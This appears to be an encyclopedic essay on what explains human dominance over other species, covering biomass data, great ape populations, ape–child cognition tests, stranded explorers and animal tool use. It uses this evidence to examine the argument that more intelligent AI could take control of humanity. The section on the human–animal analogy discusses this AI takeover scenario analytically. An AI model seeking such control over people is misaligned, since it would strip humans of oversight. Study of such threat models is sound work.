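# Human dominance over other species as evidence for technological and social routes to power

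## What human dominance consists of and how AI risk arguments use it

Humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and what happens to the other seven now depends mostly on what humans do. Much the same is true of elephants, whales, wolves and cattle. *Dominance* here means that one species largely determines the numbers, range and treatment of another, which has little influence in return.

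Writers who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) often cite human dominance over other species as evidence. They argue that humans took control of other species because they had better brains, so machines that outthink humans might take control of humans. The strength of this evidence depends on what produced human dominance, and anthropologists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about that. Proposed causes include the reasoning power of the individual brain, tools and weapons, know-how that passes between generations, cooperation among people, and skill at steering animals' behavior.

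### Mammals by weight, apes by number

Ecologists often compare species by biomass, the total weight of all their living members, because a head count would give a shrew and an elephant equal weight. Most later work starts from *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018), which measured biomass in carbon and estimated 0.1 billion tonnes for livestock, 0.06 for humans and 0.007 for all wild mammals. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) estimated live weight instead, at about 630 million tonnes for livestock, 390 for humans, 40 for wild marine mammals and 20 for wild land mammals. The wild land mammals amount to about 3 kilograms per person, and their total weight is about the same as that of dogs. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts livestock and pets at 59 percent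 of mammal biomass, humans at 36 percent and wild mammals at 5 percent.

The estimate for wild mammals is the least certain part of the total. Researchers have global head counts for only about 6 percent of land mammal species and estimate the rest with a statistical model. Critics led by Santini started from local population densities and got 55 million tonnes for 158 species alone. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, answered that this figure implies far more animals than specialists think exist, with ten species making up some 85 percent of the weight. The dispute hardly matters here, because even 55 million tonnes is only about a twentieth of what humans and livestock weigh.

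Animals can match humans in total weight without dominating other species. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the world's termites weigh roughly as much as its people, and so does a single species of Antarctic krill. The mammal figures are better evidence of dominance because human actions largely produced them. There are so many cattle because people breed them, and so few wild mammals largely because people hunted them and took their land.

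Weight also leaves out what people do with machines. Weizmann Institute's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) describes a measure that multiplies a species' total weight by the distance its members travel in a year. By that measure, humans move 40 times as much as all wild land mammals, birds and arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) combined. Vehicles account for about four-fifths of the human total, but walking alone is six times the animals' figure. The underlying paper, *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, allows for a threefold error in the land animals' figure, which would still leave it below the human total.

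Head counts are more useful for the great apes. Chimpanzees once numbered one to two million and now number fewer than 460,000, according to *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures* (Wessling, Whiten and colleagues, 2025). *Great Apes (Hominidae spp.)* (2018), a draft status report for CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, estimates that there were about 360,000 western lowland gorillas in 2013 and probably some 316,000 by 2018. It gives a minimum of 15,000 to 20,000 for bonobos. Grauer's gorilla, a subspecies in eastern Congo, fell from 16,900 in 1995 to about 3,800 twenty years later. Xinhua's *Survey shows Sumatran orangutan population decline amid conservation challenges* (2026) reports an official estimate of 11,694 Sumatran orangutans and 716 Tapanuli orangutans, a separate species also found on Sumatra. With more than eight billion people alive, there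 is roughly one African ape for every ten thousand humans.

Great ape numbers are evidence of human dominance because they depend on what people do. Low numbers alone would not show dominance, since a species can be rare for many reasons. The CITES report found that chimpanzee density varies with the presence of forest guards, the distance to the nearest road and the density of the human population. Every country where great apes live has made it illegal to kill or capture them, and where they survive in large numbers, it is often because someone enforces the law.

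The mountain gorilla's recovery depends on human decisions as much as its decline did, and gorillas have no comparable influence over people. Gorilla Journal's *GRASP & IUCN Great Apes Status Report 2018* notes that it is the only one of the fourteen great ape subspecies not in decline. Its numbers in the Virunga Mountains had fallen to about 250 by 1981. Censuses in 2015 and 2018 put the world total at 1,063, and Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) reports a further rise in a new count. A Ugandan official interviewed by Xinhua partly credited a scheme that shares tourist revenue with people living near the gorillas. He also named diseases caught from humans as one of the biggest remaining threats.

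### When dominance appeared

Mongabay's *Ebola, twins and women-led conservation* (2026) dates the split between the human and gorilla lineages to about 8 to 10 million years ago. The human and chimpanzee lineages split later, perhaps 6 or 7 million years ago, and biologists call every species on the human side of that split a *hominin*. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old. For most of the time since then, hominins had few effects on other species that archaeologists can agree on. *Homo sapiens* appeared around 300,000 years ago, and for a long time its arrival made no obvious difference.

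Bar-On and colleagues estimate that around half of all land mammal species heavier than 40 kilograms were lost between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, with human activity as a contributing cause. How much humans contributed relative to climate depends on the evidence on hunting. According to Our World in Data, there were probably fewer than five million people alive at the time. Five million people averaging 50 kilograms each would weigh 250,000 tonnes, about a quarter of one percent of the weight of the land mammals around them, so numbers don't explain what made humans dangerous to mammoths.

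The human population grew with farming, which began a little over 10,000 years ago, and then with industry. It was about 600 million in 1700, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*, and rose from one billion to eight billion in barely two centuries. Estimates of the total weight of land mammals follow the same course. In the table below, the three earlier rows come from Our World in Data and the last comes from Greenspoon and colleagues.

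| | Wild land mammals (million tonnes) | Humans and livestock (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years ago | 120 | almost nothing |
| 10,000 years ago | 90 | under 1 |
| 1850 | 50 | 200 |
| Today | 20 | 1,020 |

The older figures for wild animals deserve some caution. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that people who cite the prehistoric baseline have mostly ignored its uncertainty, and Our World in Data makes a similar point about the wild-mammal figure for 1850. But no plausible correction would remove the trend in the right-hand column.

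Most of this growth came after the last large change in the human brain. Skulls from 300,000 years ago already held brains within the modern range of sizes. Brain shape kept changing for longer. Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz measured fossil braincases in 2018 and found that it reached its present form between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. A late change in the brain might therefore help explain the first extinctions, but it can't plausibly explain the steam engine.

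A difference in brains could explain why humans rather than chimpanzees came to dominate other species, because chimpanzees had just as long and built nothing comparable. But it is a poor explanation for why this happened in the last 50,000 years rather than the 250,000 before them, which calls for something that changed while the brain mostly stayed the same. Someone who credits intelligence could reply that the brain crossed some threshold and dominance was then a matter of time. The dates are consistent with that reply, but not with the idea that a human brain alone quickly brings power over other species, because humans went roughly 250,000 years without it.

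### The human–animal analogy

The *human–animal analogy* is the argument that a more intelligent AI would stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees, gorillas or other animals. Its best-known version is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans would likewise come to depend on a machine superintelligence. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines. He adds that the gorillas' ancestors gave rise to the lineage that now controls them, much as humans would have made the machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares open *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superhuman AI would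 kill everyone, with a chapter titled *Humanity's Special Power*, by which they mean intelligence. They then ask whether machines could have more of it than people and whether it has any practical ceiling.

Put together from these versions, the argument runs:

1. Humans dominate gorillas, chimpanzees and most other large animals.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent, since they are not stronger, faster or better armed by nature.
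3. A similar gap in intelligence between other kinds of agent would have a similar result.
4. Machines could come to exceed humans in intelligence by such a gap.
5. So if people build such machines, the future of humanity will depend more on what the machines do than on what humans do.

Even if machines took control from people, it would not follow that they would treat people badly. Humans dominate mountain gorillas as thoroughly as any animal, yet the gorillas are doing better than they were in 1981. Getting from loss of control to catastrophe requires the further premise that the machines would not care enough about people to leave them room. Apes are a natural model for this premise too, because the harm people do to them is mostly a by-product of wanting other things. Hunters in West and Central Africa do not usually set out after apes in particular, according to Gorilla Journal. The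 mines, logging roads and plantations that remove ape habitat are there for metal, timber and palm oil.

The population figures leave little doubt about the first premise. The fourth is about machines, so no fact about apes could settle it. The argument therefore depends mainly on the second and third, and the problem is that "intelligence" may change meaning between premises. In premise 4 it means something that a machine has. If in premise 2 it means something that a whole species worked out over thousands of generations, the two premises are about different things and the conclusion doesn't follow.

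Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a modest human advantage in general intelligence that led to language, technology and complex social organisation, and that compounded as each generation built on the last. In this account, intelligence is the initial cause, but much of humanity's power comes from the developments that followed.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who also warns about AI, emphasizes cooperation instead. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, Ord (2020) says that a single human on the savanna was unremarkable next to a cheetah, a lion or a gazelle. Teamwork set humans apart, at first among the few dozen members of a band. Ord thinks cooperation across time mattered much more, as people made small innovations and passed them on to their children. Farming then raised the number of people cooperating in this way from tens of thousands to millions, and science and industry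 sped up the accumulation of innovations again. By Ord's count, about a hundred billion people have contributed.

Ord still ranks AI as the largest threat to humanity's future in *The Precipice* (2020). He argues that if humans build something more intelligent than themselves, they should expect to lose their place as the most powerful species too, unless they have a very good plan. So one can hold a cooperative account of human success and still fear AI, but the fear then needs a somewhat different argument. A single very capable machine is the main worry if humans became dominant through individual reasoning, but if they did so through cooperation and inheritance, the worry is more like a large population of machines that pool what they learn.

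### Power over nature and power over other agents

"Power" can mean power over nature or power over other agents, and a species can have one without the other. Beavers have power over nature. A family of them can dam a stream, flood a valley floor and change which plants and animals live there by moving wood and mud. The common cuckoo has power over other agents. Its chick hatches in a reed warbler's nest, pushes out the warbler's eggs and then calls so fast that it sounds like a whole brood, and the warblers wear themselves out feeding it. The chick has no tools and could not overpower an adult warbler, so it relies on the parents' instincts to get what it needs.

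A *technological route to power* means gaining control by changing the physical world, as the beaver does, with tools, weapons, fire, buildings or machines. A *social route to power* means gaining control through other minds, by cooperating with them, persuading them or exploiting their instincts, as the cuckoo does. Presumably neither animal understands much of what it is doing, so neither route requires high intelligence in its simple forms. Humans are unusual in using both routes on almost every species they meet, and in finding new ways to do so within a lifetime.

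In practice, the technological and social routes interact. A hunter who shoots a gorilla uses the technological route, but the gun works better on gorillas than on chimpanzees because of how gorillas treat one another. According to the CITES report, a male gorilla will stand and defend his family against a hunter, which endangers him and the group, while chimpanzees escape quietly.

### Five candidate causes

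"Social" covers two different things. *Cooperation among the dominant* is members of the controlling group working together, however well or poorly they understand the animals they control, as when a band of hunters surrounds a mammoth. *Social control of the dominated* is steering animals through their own social behaviour, such as following, bonding or fear, as when a shepherd, possibly working alone, has a flock follow a lead animal.

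With those two apart there are five candidates, and each leads one to expect different things of the evidence.

| Cause | What one should find if it did most of the work | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual intelligence: what one mind can work out without knowledge inherited from others | People far outdo apes on problems that nobody taught them to solve, and newcomers to a strange country soon reason their way to a living | Capable people starve where the locals eat well |
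| Physical technology | Dominance begins when and where effective weapons do, and tool-using animals have a little of it | Very long periods with tools and no gain in power |
| Transmission of know-how | Tools improve past anything one person could invent, fastest in large and well-connected populations, and small isolated groups lose skills | Individuals reinvent the same tools from scratch |
| Cooperation among the dominant | Groups with simple weapons kill prey that no individual could, and larger alliances displace smaller ones | Animals that cooperate just as closely and dominate nothing |
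| Social control of the dominated | People have the firmest hold on species that herd, follow or bond, and a weak one on loners | Species that people confined or wiped out without ever steering them |

These causes multiply one another's effects, so their contributions don't add up to a hundred percent. A spear is of little use against an elephant to someone hunting alone, and nobody makes a good spear without having watched somebody else do it. The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases where one cause is present and another is missing. A castaway, for example, has a human brain but no group, while a termite colony has very close cooperation but hardly any brain. Despite their large total biomass, termites have little control over what happens to other species.

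The biomass figures count somewhat against the last row of the table. Livestock make up about nine-tenths of the weight of all non-human mammals, and most of them belong to herding species that people manage partly through the herd. By weight, then, people steer most of the mammals they dominate. They do not steer gorillas or whales, and they did not steer mammoths. People reduced whale populations by industrial hunting, mostly in the middle of the twentieth century, without needing to lead, tame or befriend the whales. According to the Weizmann Institute, the total weight of marine mammals is now only about 30 percent of what it was in 1850.

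## How much individual intelligence explains

If humans dominate other species because individual humans reason better, a person should easily beat a chimpanzee at problems that are new to both. This is hard to test with adults, because their performance also reflects decades of language, schooling and techniques learned from other people. Psychologists have therefore mostly compared apes with very young children, who have had less time to learn from others.

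### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

The best-known comparison, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007), tested 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each participant did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a reward as its cup moves, and six were about other minds, such as working out what someone is trying and failing to do.

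The researchers wanted to distinguish between two hypotheses. If humans simply have more general intelligence, children should lead by a similar margin on every task. If humans instead evolved special skills for learning from one another, young children should lead only on the social tasks, then pull ahead on the others after using those skills to learn what adults know.

The children and the chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high as either ape species on the social tasks. The table shows the averages and the results for some individual tasks, as percentages correct.

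| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks, average** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Tracking a reward that changes place | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Finding a hidden reward from the shape it gives its cover | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Raking in a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| **Social tasks, average** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
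| Copying a solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Working out what someone intends | 85 | 59 | 56 |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

Both averages depend heavily on a single task. The tie on physical tasks is due in large part to the stick task, which each participant tried only once. Without it, the toddlers average about 80 percent on the remaining causal tasks and the chimpanzees about 63. Copying makes up a third of the social average although it took only three trials, and without it the toddlers' lead shrinks from 38 points to about 20. So the toddlers were far better at copying, clearly better at reading people, somewhat better at inferring what they could not see, and no better at space or number.

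A human ran every test, which might have put the apes at a disadvantage on the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues replied that earlier studies using apes as partners gave no sign of this, and that the apes approached strange people and objects more boldly than the children did. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) still criticises this whole line of research, comparing it to early IQ testing, which treated unfamiliarity with American customs as low intelligence. Sanctuary apes have rarely had people pointing things out to them all day, as toddlers have. In an older pointing experiment, the only two apes with that kind of upbringing, an orangutan named Chantek and a chimpanzee named Erika, did about as well as the children. Leavens and colleagues also object that researchers test apes in cages, recruit children through advertisements, and compare two-year-olds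 with apes as old as 21.

The cage probably doesn't explain the gap between the apes' and children's scores. *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions* describes an experiment in which toddlers had to follow a cue to a hidden object from behind a barrier, and they still scored at ceiling. The children in Herrmann's experiment also faced the tester through a plexiglass window for most tasks. Differences in upbringing are harder to rule out, because the closest thing to a fair comparison involved only two apes, too few to settle the question.

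*Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber 2014) is a better test of the age objection because it compared 48 children with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages, from two to four. At two, the children and apes did equally well on physical tasks, but the children did better on social ones. By four, the children led on both, while the apes' physical scores had not changed since age two. A three-year follow-up of 44 young apes supported the pattern. The study removes the worry about comparing toddlers with elderly apes, but it isn't an independent replication, because Herrmann was one of Wobber's co-authors and most of the apes were again sanctuary orphans.

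Four-year-olds have not been to school, so their lead on physical tasks could come from the way human brains mature or from two more years of conversation with adults. Testing these explanations separately would be unethical because it would require raising children without that conversation.

The tests may also be too coarse to measure raw brainpower well. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored much like the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* puts ravens, whose brains weigh around 15 grams, at about that level too. If ravens can match chimpanzees on these tests, then equal scores for chimpanzees and toddlers are weak evidence that the two are equally intelligent. The children's large lead on copying is harder to dismiss,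 because a coarse test would tend to hide differences rather than create them.

### Ayumu and the numerals

The most famous case of a chimpanzee beating people was in a test of memory. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Inoue and Matsuzawa taught chimpanzees the order of the numerals from 1 to 9 on a touch screen. In the critical test, five numerals appeared in random places and were then covered by white squares, which the chimpanzee had to touch in the order of the numerals underneath. At the shortest setting, the numerals stayed visible for 210 milliseconds, which is too short a time to look around the screen.

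A young male chimpanzee called Ayumu got about 80 percent of trials right no matter how short the display was. Nine university students did worse as the display got shorter, and at 210 milliseconds they scored far below him. His mother, Ai, did worse than the students, so the results don't simply reflect a difference between species.

Ayumu had also practised much more than the people he was compared with. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) report that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after training on the task. In *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan put a version online as a game, which about 170 people played. With five numerals, 66 players came within 5 percent of Ayumu's score, although this version was easier because the numerals always ran from 1 upwards without gaps. Ayumu may still be ahead on longer lists. Matsuzawa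 has reported chimpanzees getting 80 percent right with eight numerals, while the best online player at nine got 18 percent.

Practised humans therefore match Ayumu on the original task, which refutes the claim that chimpanzees have better memories in general. Humans don't have much of an advantage either. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Chimpanzees' working memory similar to ours*, the two species have similar working memory, but people, unlike the chimpanzees, use search strategies to reduce how much they have to remember. Human dominance probably doesn't come from an ability to hold more items in mind for a few seconds.

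### The cognitive niche

The best case for individual intelligence is the *cognitive niche hypothesis*, which holds that humans succeed mainly by reasoning about cause and effect and exploiting what they learn, helped by language and cooperation. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) argues in *The Cognitive Niche* that humans evolved to live this way.

The argument depends on people inventing ways to exploit other species faster than those species can evolve defences. Plants and animals protect themselves with poison, thorns, armour and flight, which take many generations to change. A person who understands why an animal uses a particular path can set a snare there the same day. The animal's descendants might eventually evolve some wariness of snares, but by then people will have devised other methods. The same ability lets people detoxify a root or drive a herd toward a cliff, and it works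 in places where their ancestors never lived. That would explain how one species came to live almost everywhere without first evolving into many.

Pinker treats language and cooperation as complements to intelligence. Know-how is unusually good to trade because the giver keeps it, and language makes it easy to pass on. But animals benefit from this trade only if they first have some know-how worth trading. So reasoning can still come first in the hypothesis, even if people share nearly everything they know.

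An explanation based on individual intelligence requires humans to reason about causes in some way that apes do not. Daniel Povinelli and Sarah Dunphy-Lelii tested this in *Do chimpanzees seek explanations?* (2001) by asking chimpanzees and preschool children to stand blocks on end. One block looked like the rest but was weighted so that it fell over. Many of the children turned it over or felt its underside, apparently looking for a reason. The chimpanzees mostly kept trying to stand it up.

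Herrmann's results support the same conclusion, since the toddlers clearly outperformed both ape species on the physical tasks where a noise or a bulge revealed a hidden object. Herrmann and colleagues concede that the distinctive human ability might therefore be understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts and wishes. They suspect that this ability evolved for understanding people and was only later applied to objects, but their data can't show which use came first.

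Some apes can do this too. In 2004 Josep Call, one of Herrmann's co-authors, showed that when he shook a cup and it made no sound, some apes could work out that the food must be in the other cup. The human advantage seems to be a large difference of degree, and perhaps a greater urge to look for explanations. That may be enough for Pinker's purposes, but it doesn't explain why dominance came so long after modern-sized brains, unless the reasoning needed a long time to build on itself. In that case, the hypothesis also depends on inheritance.

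### What the growth of the brain implies

Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains and use about a fifth of the body's energy, so their benefits must have outweighed the energy they use. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tries to work out what this implies about the value of extra intelligence.

Yudkowsky's argument borrows from economics. Natural selection should distribute energy around the body until a little more of it would do as much good in the brain as in other systems, such as the immune system. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If more thinking would help very little, the brain should shrink and the saved energy should go to the rest of the body. Hominin brains grew instead. Yudkowsky concludes that improvements in how the brain worked must have increased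 the benefit of making it bigger, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting. He adds that the whole change took a roughly fourfold increase in brain size, not a hundredfold one, so large gains in intelligence do not always require exponentially more hardware.

This is a good argument that extra intelligence remained an advantage. It is weak evidence of how large the advantage was, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, and even weaker evidence of what the advantage was. Selection favours whatever leaves more surviving offspring, so it would have enlarged brains that helped their owners learn from elders or outmanoeuvre rivals for a mate just as surely as brains that invented better spears. Brains also seem to have stopped growing well before humans became dominant, and Neanderthal brains were at least as large as modern ones. Yudkowsky warns against crediting the brain with everything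 that separates people from chimpanzees, because any share of the credit for nuclear weapons that goes to writing or to the number of people can't also go to bigger brains.

Why the extra intelligence evolved is a separate question. *The lemur baseline* sorts the usual explanations for large primate brains into the demands of finding food, the demands of living with others, and general benefits such as faster learning. Most of the evidence comes from correlations across species, which can't easily separate causes. In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (2018), Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner instead built a mathematical model in which an individual divides its energy over a lifetime between its brain, its reproductive organs and the rest of its body. A bigger brain uses more energy but produces skills that bring in more energy. They varied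 the kinds of problem those skills had to solve and computed the brain and body that would evolve.

The model produced human-sized brains and bodies when about 60 percent of the challenges were ecological (one individual against nature), 30 percent were cooperative (a group against nature) and 10 percent were competition between groups. Competition between individuals did not contribute to this result. Cooperation tended to make brains smaller, since an individual that can rely on its partners' skills needs less brain of its own.

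This result is stronger evidence against the idea that humans got their large brains mainly by scheming against each other than it is for solitary problem-solving. It seems to support Pinker over Herrmann, because in the model the brain grew to deal with nature. But the model produces very large brains only if skills keep improving as individuals invest more in learning, and González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture made this possible by giving people enough worth learning. The result also depends on assumptions about how skill turns into food, which nobody can measure in an extinct hominin.

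### Stranded explorers

Another way to test how much individual intelligence explains is to see whether people can survive in places their own culture has not prepared them for. Explorers have repeatedly gone to such places, and the philosopher Neil Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, uses their deaths to argue against Pinker. He follows Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who defend the rival *cultural niche hypothesis* that humans succeed mainly by inheriting know-how they could not have worked out themselves.

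In 1846 sea ice trapped two British ships under Sir John Franklin off King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. Franklin was on his fourth Arctic expedition and had prepared for a long stay. The Netsilik, the Inuit who live in the area, consider the island rich in resources. All 129 of Franklin's men died. A little over fifty years later the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there safely, largely because the Netsilik taught him how to live there.

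Surviving an Arctic winter took a great deal of knowledge. To make winter clothing, people had to hunt caribou, stretch, scrape and moisten the skins, and sew parkas that held heat but let sweat escape. They also needed several layers of differently made stockings and two kinds of boot. The central Inuit built snow houses and kept them above 10°C inside when it was below −25°C outside, while the walls stayed close enough to freezing not to melt. No one person invented all of this, and it's hard to see how anyone could have done so before starving.

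The Burke and Wills expedition across Australia ended similarly in 1861. Aboriginal people gave the explorers cakes made from nardoo, a fern whose seed-like spore cases are edible if prepared properly. The explorers refused further help and made their own. They ground the spore cases and mixed the powder with water, as they had seen others do, but did not roast the cases. The cakes filled their stomachs but deprived them of vitamin B, which probably hastened their deaths. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha people took him in and fed him.

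The explorers' failures had other causes too. By the time Franklin's crews abandoned their ships in 1848, he and 23 others were already dead, and historians still argue over how much scurvy, tuberculosis and lead poisoning had weakened the 105 survivors. The Netsilik lived in small bands that moved with the game, and a hundred sick men in one place might have starved even with Netsilik skills. Amundsen, by contrast, had a crew of six. Burke and Wills had just walked most of the way across a continent and back on short rations, and in the end they failed partly because they were unwilling to accept help.

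Even so, the cases are strong evidence that human reasoning alone is not enough. Healthy explorers in smaller parties might have lasted longer, but they were very unlikely to reinvent the snow house and the parka. The nardoo case is especially strong evidence because the explorers had the plant and the method, and had seen the method demonstrated, but still could not work out which step mattered.

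The explorers' failures are much weaker evidence that individual intelligence is unimportant. Franklin's crew and the Netsilik had the same kind of brain and differed in know-how, so comparing them can only show what know-how adds. What the brain adds is fairly clear from comparing how well different species learn the same know-how. Amundsen learned to live on King William Island in two years, but even the best teachers in the Arctic could not have taught a chimpanzee to do it. Pinker could add that his hypothesis doesn't require one crew to work out how to survive in the Arctic in a season. It allows people to pool their reasoning over generations, which is presumably how they developed the parka. The explorers' failures refute the view that a human placed in any environment will work out how to master it, but it isn't clear that Pinker holds that view.

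### Do smarter animals generally win?

The human–animal analogy assumes that more intelligent species generally come to control less intelligent ones. If that is true, the same pattern should hold between other animals.

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on a discussion forum, compares chimpanzees with leopards. Chimpanzees are presumably smarter, yet leopards kill them. The primatologist Christophe Boesch reported in 1991 that leopards were a major cause of death among the chimpanzees of the Taï forest in Ivory Coast. Chimpanzees do mob leopards, and researchers in Tanzania once watched a group kill a cub, but chimpanzees do not control how many leopards there are or where leopards live.

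Katja Grace (2022) compares elephants with gnats in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Elephants are much more intelligent, but they have not won anything from gnats or gained any obvious control over them. Mosquitoes are a better example, since elephants and gnats arguably hardly compete. People very much want to be rid of the mosquito species that carry malaria, but the disease still kills roughly 600,000 people a year. Humans have had impressive success mainly against large animals.

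A predator can devastate its prey whether or not it is the more intelligent species. At Ngogo in Uganda, chimpanzees hunted the less intelligent red colobus monkeys so heavily that the monkeys' numbers collapsed. But the brown tree snake needed no superior intelligence to wipe out most of the native forest birds on Guam after people accidentally brought it there.

Intelligence is not strongly tied to power among people either. Grace cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than an average person, which is an advantage but not dominance. This comparison is less useful than the ones between species, because clever and average people use the same inherited technology and live under the same laws. It mostly shows that intelligence gives people little control over others when everything else is shared.

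So control doesn't seem to increase steadily with intelligence. Defenders of the analogy can still argue that intelligence brings little power until it passes some threshold, after which it brings a great deal, and that only humans have passed it. Leopards and gnats are not evidence for or against this, so any evidence for a threshold has to come from humans alone.

Only humans have crossed the threshold, which makes it hard to tell what the threshold consists of. Humans differ from chimpanzees in grammar, teaching, cooking, accurate throwing, group size and much else, and in a sample of one, each of these correlates perfectly with dominance. In the replies to the forum post, one commenter puts the threshold at making better weapons than other animals are born with, another at artificial shelter and stored food, and several at accumulating knowledge across generations. These proposals all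 fit the facts about living species equally well. Testing them against each other requires cases that have some of these traits without the others, and most of those are tool-using animals or extinct hominins.

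## Tool use that does not improve, in animals and early hominins

Chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and some crows use tools, and hominins flaked stone for about three million years before they had much clear effect on other species. None of these tool users dominated the animals around them, so tools alone are not enough for dominance. Hominin tools also changed very little for most of that time, which suggests that dominance depends less on having tools than on being able to keep improving them.

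### Nuts, seeds and grubs

Chimpanzees in many parts of Africa fish for termites. They pick a thin stem, open a hole in the mound, push the stem in and pull it out with termites clinging to it. Nut cracking is harder, because the chimpanzee has to position a nut properly on an anvil, either a flat stone or a root, and then strike it accurately with another stone. According to *Do Chimpanzees Use Weight to Select Hammer Tools?*, young chimpanzees at Bossou in Guinea first manage this between the ages of three and a half and six, and some members of nut-cracking communities never do.

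Chimpanzees' nut-cracking techniques differ from place to place. *Revisiting Panda 100, the first archaeological chimpanzee nut-cracking site* (Proffitt, Haslam and colleagues, 2018) describes chimpanzees in the Taï forest that crack five kinds of nut. The very hard nuts of the Panda tree require a hammer weighing 3 to 15 kilograms, which the chimpanzees often have to carry to the tree. Chimpanzees at Bossou use smaller stones on softer oil-palm nuts, often with anvils light enough to move.

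Mercader, Barton and colleagues (2007) showed in *4,300-Year-old chimpanzee sites and the origins of percussive stone technology* that Taï chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stones for at least 4,300 years. They recovered 206 pieces of stone, some with starch still on them, that resembled the debris of modern nut cracking, according to Scientific American. To check that the stones were tools, Mercader and two co-authors examined a set of 90 without knowing where each came from. The set included stones from a 5,000-year-old human site in Canada, according to Science News' *Chimpanzee Stone Age*. The chimpanzee stones are older than the first farming villages in that part of the forest. People have gone from bronze tools to satellites since then, but as far as anyone can tell, the chimpanzees' technique has not changed.

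Capuchin monkeys in Brazil have a shorter record, but it shows change. Falótico, Proffitt and colleagues (2019), in *Three thousand years of wild capuchin stone tool use*, dug at a site where capuchins still crack cashew nuts and found 122 stone tools and fragments from four periods. The oldest hammers, from about 3,000 to 2,400 years ago, are small and badly battered, probably because the monkeys were pounding small, soft foods and kept hitting the stone underneath. By about 250 years ago the hammers were larger, which suits harder foods. The most recent ones fall in between and have cashew residue on them.

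Over some 450 generations, the capuchins' food seems to have changed, but they were still hitting it with stones they had not shaped. Falótico and colleagues can't tell whether one population changed its habits, whether several groups with different habits used the site in turn, or whether the cashew trees came and went. For humans, 450 generations ago is roughly when farming began.

New Caledonian crows are the best candidates for animals that have improved a tool. They tear strips from the barbed leaves of pandanus plants and use them to pull out grubs. The strips can be wide, narrow, or stepped, with a sturdy end for the crow to hold and a thin tip. Each strip leaves its outline on the leaf. In 2003, Gavin Hunt and Russell Gray recorded about 5,500 of these outlines at 21 sites and argued that all three designs came from a single early one. But crows don't need to be taught to use tools.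 In 2005, Ben Kenward and colleagues reported that four hand-reared crows had all started using twigs to get food, including two that had never seen anyone do it. It is less clear whether a crow could come up with the stepped design alone.

### What an animal can find alone

Tools could not improve much if every generation had to work them out again. In 2009 Claudio Tennie, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello proposed that apes are in roughly this position. They used the term *zone of latent solutions* for everything that a member of a species could invent alone under suitable conditions. On this view, apes learn from one another where the nuts are, or that stones have something to do with them, but not the technique for cracking them. These hints make each ape more likely to work out the technique for itself, so a whole community ends up with the same habit. But know-how can't build up, because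 no ape acquires a technique it couldn't have invented alone.

Animals do reinvent many tool behaviors. Individual capuchins can clearly work out their species' tool behaviors on their own, including those that use stones, according to *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*. *Parsimony, homology and the continuity of stone tool use in the hominin clade* describes long-tailed macaques of a subspecies that nobody had seen using tools. They began using stone tools to get food when the pandemic kept away the tourists who fed them.

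Chimpanzee nut cracking is the main disputed case. In *Field experiments find no evidence that chimpanzee nut cracking can be independently innovated*, Koops, Soumah and colleagues (2022) tested whether wild chimpanzees at Seringbara in Guinea would start cracking nuts on their own. These chimpanzees live near Bossou but do not crack nuts. In four experiments, the researchers left out oil-palm nuts with stones, a whole bunch of palm fruit, nuts that were already cracked, and coula nuts with stones. Hidden cameras filmed the sites for months at a time. According to an AFP report, *Copy or innovate?* (2022), between 16 and 53 chimpanzees visited each experiment, and none tried to crack a nut.

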